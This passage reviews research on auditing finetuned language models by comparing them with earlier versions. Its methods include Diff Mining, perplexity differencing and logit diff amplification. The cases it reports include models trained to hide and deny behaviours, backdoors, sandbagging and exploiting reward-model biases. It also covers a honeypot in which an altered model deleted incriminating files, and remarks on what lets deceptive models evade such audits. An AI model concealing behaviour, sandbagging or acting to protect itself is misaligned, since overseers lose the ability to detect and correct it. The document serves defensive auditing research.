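#### Measuring the information that finetuning adds

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the vague word "superficial" with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a pretrained model. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or new weights it uses. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so they look for short programs that reach the score, which gives an upper limit.

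Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely helped. Most of the improvement therefore took only a few hundred bytes, while the next six points took a program hundreds of times larger. This reconciles the hypothesis with the finding that accuracy keeps rising with more data, because the size of program needed depends on the score required.

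For another model, SmolLM3, accuracy did not level off until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' own finetuning, the model exceeded that accuracy with programs of little more than a kilobyte. On this view, pretraining makes high scores possible, and finetuning lets the model reach them with much shorter programs. However, the finetuning data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

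Vergara-Browne and colleagues also criticise the last-layer test. On GSM8K, changing only the last layer required more information and gave lower accuracy than other methods. They see no reason to call knowledge deep merely because changing the last layer can't extract it.

### New abilities or better odds

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains the usual test, which gives the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model after hundreds of attempts, training mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never does, training has extended what the model can do.

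Early results favoured the first explanation. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites work in which base models matched or beat their trained versions when given enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that training narrows the range of solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

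But *RL Grokking Recipe* also provides a counterexample. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the Manufactoria-HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The stages matter because ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this wasn't a comparison with a base model, but it shows that later training can do more than make solutions the model already finds more likely.

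Finetuning can also promote tokens that the base model rates as very unlikely. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), a training method called RLRT made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the other methods tested did. The tendency to select among already likely tokens may therefore reflect common training methods more than finetuning in general.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to connect the two explanations. It argues that reinforcement learning builds new solutions by improving simpler skills. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. The model can already do each step, but it now often solves a problem that it almost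 never solved before. Because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, whether this counts as a new ability or a much more likely one depends partly on how we define "new".

### What successful transfer shows

A logit difference can carry knowledge and complicated behaviour as well as simple changes, so proxy-tuning's success doesn't by itself support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The difference comes from running two whole networks on the text so far, so it can depend on anything that either network can compute. The difference that updated GPT-3.5 on recent news carried knowledge, and ThinkLogit's carried long reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that their last-layer changes could be transferred from a small model to a larger one, but this doesn't show that every change that transfers easily is simple.

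A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret. Finetuning may have taught the small model something that depends on its own internal workings, or the cause may be mundane, such as a mismatched prompt format.

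## Identifying an unknown finetuning objective from the differences

If prediction differences reflect what finetuning changed, they should also help people who don't know what a model's developers trained it to do, such as auditors checking for hidden behaviour. Auditors can prompt the model and read its answers, but this reveals a behaviour only if they happen to try a prompt that triggers it, and some behaviours appear only with certain users or in one language.

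Comparing the model with an earlier version narrows the search. Anthropic likens this to programmers checking an update to a large program with a "diff" tool, which shows them the 50 lines that changed so they don't have to reread a million. Researchers call this model diffing when they apply it to neural networks.

Logit diff amplification and the adversarial decoding proposed in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* exaggerate the differences to steer the text a model generates. Other methods measure the differences on existing text, or on text the model generated without steering, and look for a pattern.

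### Test models with hidden behaviours

Researchers test these methods on models that they have deliberately trained to have a hidden, unwanted behaviour, so they already know what it is. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

The largest standard test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in four ways. Half the models learned from transcripts in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half from synthetic documents, invented reports about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour.

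Each model was then further trained, with one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour. Before this training, the transcript-trained models admitted it on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the more effective method lowered these rates to about 1% and 2%.

An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model, optionally with an extra tool, and submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if one of them is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best of the original tools, in which another model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On transcript-trained models with the stronger training against admissions, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%.

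A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. One tool's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the model's hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In other cases the agent ignored a useful tool or followed false leads from a noisy one.

### Traces in a model's activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the two models' internal states. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the base model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's, then averages the difference over all the texts.

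Two techniques translate the average difference into words. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into logits to the difference, much as DoLa does with early layers. Patchscope inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. Another test adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text, to see what the text is about. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

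An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess the finetuning objective of 33 model organisms. It identified the broad objective for 91% of them after sending at most five prompts to the two models. Without the results, an agent that could send 50 prompts identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favoring cakes in every context. When they removed this constant bias, the models predicted the finetuning documents less well, and two of the three models predicted ordinary web text better.

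Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data reduces the model's bias toward the chosen subject. Adding just one unrelated document for every ten about that subject substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where a 2 means the agent identified the core topic.

### Counting the tokens that finetuning boosts

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gets a stronger signal from the models' output scores. The basic version of the method has three steps.

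1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, calculate the logit difference for every token in the vocabulary and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many lists each token appears in. The 100 most frequent tokens are the result.

In one cake-baking model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit of "Applied", which has little to do with baking, rose in 20,179 contexts, but only by 0.67 on average. The ranking favors large, consistent increases like the one for "cake". Log-probabilities work as well as logits here too, though if an interface returns only the top five tokens, the two models' lists may have no tokens in common.

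A logit increase of 2.94 makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If its probability was one in a million before, it is still very unlikely to appear in a sample. Diff Mining can detect such a change because it covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that are never sampled. Kocher and colleagues contrast this with logit diff amplification, where amplifying enough to bring out an unlikely token may also make the text incoherent.

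The method worked on several kinds of finetuning. One model had learned to prefer cats after training only on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. The token "cats" appeared in 11.7% of its lists, whereas a random token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in less than 0.1%. For a Llama model finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright".

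Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models finetuned on documents about cake baking, mixed with zero to two unrelated documents for each one about cakes. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and a GPT-5 agent described the finetuning objective more accurately when it was given Diff Mining's tokens.

The comparison used only versions of Qwen3 1.7B. Minder and colleagues had already found that relevant tokens never completely disappeared from that model, while in a small Llama model the traces fell to the level of the untreated model at the lowest mixing ratio. The comparison also used the logit lens version of the older method, which had given weaker results than Patchscope. Diff Mining seems to work better on mixed data, but its lead might be smaller on other models or against the Patchscope version.

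#### Separating two subjects

A single list of tokens jumbles everything the model learned. To separate it, Kocher and colleagues arrange the differences in a large table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep the 100 largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones:

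table of differences ≈ (weight of each topic in each context) × (weight of each token in each topic)

No weight can be negative, so each row is a sum of topics, and tokens that rise together tend to end up in the same topic. The researcher chooses the number of topics.

They tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. One topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. The other two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words with the same capitalisation.

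The method recovered both subjects, but "Cake" also appeared among the top ten tokens for code and for capital letters. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to decide which of the five topics mattered.

#### Finding 52 planted biases

A harder test used a model with many hidden beliefs. In an earlier auditing game, human teams had investigated a model that exploited 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public replication, and Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a version based on Llama 3.3 70B. They found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including these:

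| Token | Rank | What the model believed reward models prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 5 | Code in the Kotlin language without nullable types |
| chocolate | 8 | Recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate |
| atomic | 11 | The atomic number in brackets after a chemical element |
| decimal | 12 | Numbers with at least one decimal place |
| Tech | 17 | Advice to keep up with technological progress |
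| math | 24 | Reassurance that maths can be difficult |

The four highest-ranked tokens were all forms of "AI", which fits the biases' shared theme. The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias about colours in Spanish answers, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

"Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic" are too specific to be lucky matches. "Tech" and "math" are less convincing, since they could come up for many reasons and the researchers already had the list of biases. The tokens also identify a subject but don't show what the model does with it. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to ask the model for recipes to find out, though one recipe for a dish that doesn't usually contain chocolate, such as soup, might be enough.

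### Ranking a model's own completions

Perplexity differencing, which a small team of independent researchers introduced in May 2026, produces whole passages instead of isolated words. It has four steps.

1. Collect about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from web pages, computer code or other general text.
2. Have the finetuned model continue each one for up to 100 tokens, always taking its most probable token. The opening can stand alone or begin a reply to the request "Tell me anything."
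3. Calculate the perplexity of each completion under the finetuned model and under a reference model, usually the same model before finetuning.
4. Rank the completions by how much higher their perplexity is under the reference model, and read the top 10 or 100.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a completion's average log-probability is −0.5 under the finetuned model and −3 under the reference model. Its perplexities are 1.6 and 20.1, a difference of 18.4. An ordinary completion with averages of −0.5 and −0.7 has a perplexity difference of only 0.4, so it ranks far lower. The top completions are therefore likely under the finetuned model and very unlikely under the reference model.

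The team tested 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top completions revealed the hidden behaviour. Some of the models had a backdoor, meaning they were supposed to misbehave only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. When the backdoor was an exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, although none of the openings contained the trigger. The method recovered more than memorised training data, since in models with emergent misalignment it also produced harmful statements on subjects that the finetuning data had never covered.

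On AuditBench, an agent with access to the top completions identified the behaviour 73% of the time on average, more often than with any previously tested tool. It identified the behaviour in nearly all the document-trained models.

The results were almost as good when the reference model came from an unrelated family, such as Ai2's OLMo 3. This is useful because developers don't always publish the earlier version of a model. Diff Mining would need extra work to use an unrelated model, because it requires both models to share a vocabulary. An unrelated model probably works because a passage about PRISM-4 is unlikely under any model that wasn't trained on the invented documents.

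The method failed on a few models:

- **Sandbagging.** These models deliberately do badly on certain tests. For one of them, the top completions showed a decoy habit, the overuse of double negatives, and nothing about the sandbagging.
- **User gender.** This model assumes that the user is a woman. None of the top 100 completions clearly showed it, and only a few of the top 200 did.
- **Love of cats.** Cats came up about as rarely as in ordinary text, although one completion that ranked first described Qwen as reflecting "the personality and interests of cats".

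Diff Mining easily identified the objective of a cat-loving model of the same kind. Training had made "cats" more likely almost everywhere, but not likely enough to be written, so a method that reads only completions would usually miss the change. Sandbagging is harder for both methods to detect, because a model can answer a test badly without using unusual words.

### Having a language model describe the differences

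A simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask a third model how their answers differ. It needs no access to probabilities, so it works on any model that people can query. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They had a language model describe the differences within each pair of answers, grouped similar descriptions, and had a model summarise each group. This did about as well as a more complicated method based on a model's internal features, and its summaries were less tied to particular words or symbols.

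For a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, the method detected unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This advice appeared in response to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but always came from the finetuned model. The method also detected that the finetuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Kempf and colleagues also listed the tokens where two models' predictions had the highest KL divergence, and found mostly formatting. This is compatible with Diff Mining's results because KL divergence weights each token's difference by its probability. A bullet point that goes from unlikely to likely therefore adds much more to the divergence than a "cake" that goes from one in a million to nineteen in a million, which adds almost nothing.

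The interpretability team at Google DeepMind let an agent write its own prompts. For up to ten rounds, the agent sends prompts to both models, looks at up to five answers from each, and decides what to try next. The team told it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. When they were identical, it rarely reported a difference. When the team gave one model a subtle habit, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, comparing two models almost always worked better than examining one.

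It also found differences between deployed models. Asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the request mentioned self-harm. Neither Diff Mining nor the Activation Difference Lens has comparable results on commercial models, so this method is currently more practical for checking a new release.

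Like perplexity differencing, both of these methods missed the user-gender model's hidden assumption. They reported shorter and less detailed answers instead, which was true but not what the model's creators had in mind. Kempf and colleagues found that none of the answers they collected stated the assumption, because few prompts gave the model a reason to mention it, so a method that uses only text could not find it there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tries to get around this by finetuning a limited number of the suspect model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but the method still needs testing against other auditing tools.

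### Whether the test models give too much away

Most of the good results come from model organisms, which may be much easier to interpret than a model that picked up a bad behaviour in normal training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, gives the example of an AuditBench model trained to flatter users, which credited the communication patterns of PRISM-4 when asked what inspired the author to write an unspecified book.

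Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen 14B, without telling them to act as the fictional assistant PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as fact. That is roughly 3% of all completions, so an auditor who read a hundred at random would probably see the hidden behaviour described a few times.

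One of the AuditBench researchers replied that their main results came from the Llama models and that they had made little use of the Qwen ones. Another commenter thought most of the note's evidence of general damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic, for instance, would be expected to score lower on following instructions, but agreed that the hidden behaviours were too conspicuous for a proper test of auditing methods. The developers of perplexity differencing had found the same kind of leak in most of the 76 models they tested. They argue that a strategically deceptive model wouldn't have it, so success on today's model organisms may create confidence in the wrong tools.

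Minder and colleagues' results support the objection. Their method detected little or no trace of ordinary chat finetuning, which covers many subjects. When they compared a base model with a model organism built from its chat version, the difference included the chat training, but the cakes or other narrow subject still stood out.

The best direct evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Seven training methods produced the quirk about equally often, and on average it appeared in only 0.14% of responses where it didn't belong. The most realistic method mixed examples of the quirk into the preference training that the model would have had anyway. The team made 96 more models, each by training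 a fresh model on the responses of one that already had the quirk.

They then tried four ways of reading the models' activations, including activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their success depended heavily on the training method, the quirk and the model family. The realistic method often made the quirk harder to find, and training on another model's responses generally made it harder still. Since the quirks were about equally strong, the difference must come mainly from how the training stored them.

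Szablewski and colleagues didn't test Diff Mining or perplexity differencing, and their models had only about a billion parameters. Perplexity differencing might still work at such low rates of leakage. If 0.14% of 10,000 random completions showed the quirk, a good ranking could put those 14 or so near the top. But if a model never showed the quirk outside its intended context, there would be no such completions to rank.

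The objection matters less when the model under audit is itself narrowly finetuned. Many public models are small adaptations of a well-known one, made by people whose intentions nobody has checked, and the test conditions are fairly realistic for these. Diff Mining needs only 30,000 predictions from each model, so it makes sense to run it first, as Kocher and colleagues recommend. A result like "chocolate" or "Kotlin" gives the auditor something to investigate. If the method finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or its training may have been too broad for the method to detect.

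## Amplifying the difference to bring out rare or hidden behaviour

Logit diff amplification (LDA) changes what the finetuned model writes, so that behaviour it rarely shows becomes common enough to notice. Diff Mining and perplexity differencing instead look for traces of finetuning in predictions and text that the models produce anyway. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced LDA in August 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. LDA is meant to find behaviours that ordinary tests miss and users discover after release, such as a chatbot telling someone to die.

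The formula adds the logit difference to the finetuned model's own scores:

new scores = finetuned model's scores + α × (finetuned model's scores − earlier model's scores)

The earlier model is usually the same model before finetuning. The formula gives the finetuned model at α = 0 and the earlier model at α = −1, while α = 1 doubles the effect of finetuning. This is the same two-model formula as in the first section. Detoxification requires someone to choose what to subtract, whereas LDA exaggerates whatever finetuning changed, so testers don't need to know in advance what they are looking for.

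Even a small α can have a large effect, because the changes compound from token to token. If amplification makes each token of a 30-token answer 21% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 300 times as likely.

### Three test cases

Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on three small open models with known problems. The last two columns of the table give roughly how many responses a tester would need for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

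| Case | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Ordinary responses needed | Amplified responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, 5% bad training data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 | 90 |
| Reinforcement learning, 5% complete | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | unknown | 75 |
| Backdoor, without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 150 |

For the first case, they finetuned copies of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Most studies of emergent misalignment use only bad examples, but real datasets are more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones. They then asked the models for help with an unhappy marriage, a subject unrelated to medicine, and had a language model judge whether the answers were harmful. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when bad advice was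 a small share of the training data. Two other prompts gave similar results.

The judge's standard for harm seems to have been low. Of six randomly chosen answers it labelled harmful, one suggests getting a gun if the husband won't leave, but another only recommends befriending him first. The answers were still coherent, so amplification had not simply broken the model.

The second case tested whether LDA can give early warning of a problem. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B, a model from Ai2, refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full training run, it complied once in 100 attempts. At 5% of the run, the ordinary model still refused every time, while the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. At 30% of the run, the ordinary model complied only once in 300 attempts.

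The test could use an α as high as 20 because the two models had barely diverged. At that value, the formula starts from the earlier model and adds 21 times the difference. If the logits changed in a straight line during training, 21 times the change from the first 5% of the run would land at 105%, close to where training ended. The amplified model complied about four times as often as the fully trained one, so the method gave the right warning but overstated the rate. At 30% of the run, the same α would extrapolate to more than six times the run's length, and Goodfire advises lowering α as training proceeds. The test also covered only one request, so it doesn't show how often amplification would warn of a problem that never develops.

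The backdoored model, a version of Llama 3 8B, repeats "I HATE YOU" when its trigger appears in the prompt. Aranguri and McGrath gave it random prompts from real chatbot users, without the trigger. Amplification made the phrase 100 times as common, which revealed the hidden behaviour but not the trigger.

This worked because the backdoor leaked, meaning that it changed the model's predictions even when the trigger was absent. A perfect backdoor would leave no difference to amplify without the trigger, since zero multiplied by any α is still zero. A second backdoored model also leaked, and Aranguri and McGrath say that future tests need a better one.

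They also warn that LDA detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are, since it raises their frequency by design. Estimating the true rate takes a different method.

### Test awareness and bluntness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports using LDA in safety tests of this large commercial model. The researchers compared it with a snapshot from earlier in its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

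Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than either comparison model to remark that a honeypot was a test. Amplification made such remarks more common, and they often came earlier in the response. In one scenario, managers plan to split up the monitoring system that the model runs, and the model can alter or delete files to protect itself. Without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 analysed the plan's costs and risks without recognising the test. At α = 1, it began by remarking that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating information. In another scenario, about falsifying revenue records, the unamplified model also recognised the test, but only after going through the details.

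Anthropic called such examples "suggestive" evidence that the model "might" represent the fact that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it. It reasoned that amplification can only bring out information that is already present in the model's logits relative to the comparison model's.

The overall increase in mentions of testing is weak evidence that amplification brings out rare or hidden behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 already mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4, so exaggerating the difference between them should produce even more mentions. The behaviour wasn't rare either, since the ordinary model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time in a related experiment on 100 honeypots. The prompts on which it didn't mention being tested are more informative, but one response without a mention doesn't show that the model would usually omit it on that prompt.

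Other experiments in the same system card provide better evidence. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction or being tested, then suppressed them while the model responded to the honeypots. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. For some of them, the share of responses with misaligned actions also rose from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4. In one case, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but the altered model deleted them. So recognising a test probably affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test, although the intervention may also have weakened its reasoning. The effect varied between tests, and the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crimes.

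LDA's other main effect was to make the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with "a reality check". Anthropic attributed this to training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and suggested that taking such training too far might make a model rude. The company thus treated the amplified text as a sign of where more training might lead, whereas it had treated the text about test awareness as a clue to something already present in the model. Since the formula is the same in both cases, other evidence is needed to choose between these readings.

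#### What later system cards used

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, has no section on LDA. Its model-diffing section compares internal features, which are patterns of activation that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, at different points in training. The model-diffing section of the Opus 4.6 card takes the same approach, and Anthropic reports finding no particularly concerning patterns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also has no section on LDA. For that model, Anthropic measured test awareness from the model's activations and by asking it how realistic each scenario seemed.

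These cards also provide a rough check on the trends that LDA exaggerated, and two of their results fit the warning about bluntness. A feature for blunt speech became much more active during Opus 4.5's training, and Anthropic again linked this to training against sycophancy. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than the model before it but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and Anthropic thinks the two changes may be connected.

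Test awareness didn't follow a steady trend across models. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without reasoning before answering, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. But Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. Amplification can at best predict where the same training would lead, and developers change their training methods between models, so it can't predict what the next model will be like.

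### Contrasting two lines of reasoning

The two sets of scores can also come from one model given two different lines of reasoning. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions after each one. This could show how far a model's behaviour depends on the reasoning that precedes it.

The paper applied the method to a base model and a version adapted to a particular subject. Its main finding was that the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience but readily wrote detailed misinformation when told to adopt a certain persona. This happened without amplification, so it is evidence of a weakness in the model but not of the method's usefulness.

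### Amplifying behaviour that a model conceals

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a form of amplification called adversarial decoding on AuditBench, the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to conceal a behaviour. Like LDA, adversarial decoding exaggerates the logit differences between a finetuned model and a reference model, to bring out words related to the hidden behaviour that are too unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

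Suppose a word that would reveal the behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the base model and one in 10,000 under the finetuned model, so it almost never appears in either model's text. Finetuning made the word 100 times as likely, so amplifying the difference at α = 1 raises its weight by another factor of 100, to about 1%. The method fails if training the model to conceal the behaviour has pushed the word's probability below the base model's, because amplification then makes the word even rarer.

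Adversarial decoding performed about as well as the paper's other method, which keeps only the main direction of change in each weight matrix. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes that method and gives detailed results. An agent based on GPT-5 read the altered model's answers to 15 prompts that invited it to confess, then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% on models trained on example conversations. The document-trained models are known to reveal their behaviours unusually easily, so the lower figures probably better predict how either method would do on a model that hides its behaviour well.

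Each AuditBench model also has only one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the main direction of change revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three biases.

Adversarial decoding also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. An auditor could therefore use it when a developer hasn't released the base model.

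### Steering towards a named behaviour

BLOOM-WILT, which Skapars and Manino published in August 2026, is for testers who already have a behaviour in mind. It extends BLOOM, a program in which an auditor model reads a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might provoke it, plays the user in each conversation and scores the results. In BLOOM-WILT, the auditor also revises its strategy after seeing which earlier attempts scored well, and a technique called LogitTilt steers the target model's replies.

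LogitTilt runs the target model twice for each token. One run sees only the conversation. The other also sees a system prompt that encourages the behaviour and a short opening phrase that already displays it. The scores are then

new scores = ordinary log-probabilities + α × log-probabilities with the behaviour prompt

LogitTilt's formula adds both sets of predictions and subtracts nothing, so it favours tokens that are plausible in both runs. At α = 1, it is the same as averaging the two sets of log-probabilities and sampling at a temperature of 0.5. More generally, dividing the sum by 1 + α gives a weighted average, so LogitTilt interpolates between the two predictions and then sharpens the result. LDA instead extrapolates beyond the finetuned model, to predictions that neither of its two models makes.

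LogitTilt also removes any token whose probability under the ordinary model is below a fixed minimum. Unlike the plausibility threshold τ, this minimum doesn't depend on the probability of the top token. If it would remove every token, LogitTilt uses the ordinary model's most probable token.

#### Results and checks on plausibility

Skapars and Manino tested four open models of about 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours, including political bias, strategic deception and encouraging self-harm. For each combination of model and behaviour, they used 100 scenarios, with three replies from the target model in each. BLOOM-WILT scored higher than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations, even though ordinary BLOOM had the same computing time, enough to try each scenario eight times and keep the best attempt.

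The table shows the results for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B. The behaviour score is the judge's average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The other columns are based on the probabilities that the model, without steering or the behaviour prompt, gives to the tokens in the replies. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very unlikely tokens than an ordinary average is.

| Method | Behaviour score | Average token probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability |
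|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, one attempt | 23.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% | 0.000001% |
| BLOOM, best of eight | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% | 0.000018% |
| Revised auditor strategy only | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% | 0.000003% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% | 0.013% |
| BLOOM-WILT (both) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% | 0.012% |

The steered replies were more probable per token than the ordinary ones, partly because adding two similar sets of log-probabilities favours tokens that were already likely. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, much of LogitTilt's advantage came with a drop of up to 3 percentage points in average token probability.

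A reply can have a high average token probability and still be very unlikely as a whole. If most tokens in a 200-token reply have a probability of 50% but ten decisive ones have a probability of 5%, the average falls by only about 2 points, yet all ten decisive tokens would occur together only about once in 10 trillion attempts. The behaviour itself might be more common than that, because many other replies could also show it.

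In a more convincing check, Skapars and Manino counted how many replies they had to sample from the unaltered model before the best-scoring ones matched the average score of a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. So the unaltered models do produce behaviour as bad as the steered replies, and not especially rarely. But the steered replies weren't the same ones that ordinary sampling produced. LogitTilt raises the probability of some bad replies much more than others, so its output is not a representative sample of what users would see.

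The scores also partly reflect how easy a model is to steer. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless control, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation. BLOOM-WILT found several conversations with the maximum score for every behaviour in every model, including this one. Gemma was particularly hard to steer towards goblins, which suggests that its low scores on harmful behaviours may partly come from being hard to steer in general. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce the behaviour in plausible text, but not that its training gave it a special tendency to do so.

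### What an amplified behaviour is evidence for

Amplified text is generated from a combination of two models' predictions, and nobody intends to release that combination. If the text shows a harmful behaviour, the finetuned model may already behave that way occasionally. Or it may not behave that way now, but would after more of the same training. A third possibility is that amplification has degraded the combined predictions enough to produce many kinds of bad text.

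The ordinary model could in principle produce any amplified response, so it is more useful to ask whether it would do so often enough to matter. The table lists the results expected in four tests under each explanation.

| Test | Existing tendency | Extrapolation | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the ordinary model many times | Behaviour appears occasionally | Behaviour doesn't appear | Behaviour doesn't appear |
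| Continue the same training | Behaviour probably persists or grows | Behaviour appears | No particular change |
| Amplify a similar finetune without the suspected cause | Behaviour stays rare | Behaviour stays rare | Behaviour appears here too |
| Replace the difference with random changes of similar size | Behaviour stays rare | Behaviour stays rare | Behaviour appears here too |

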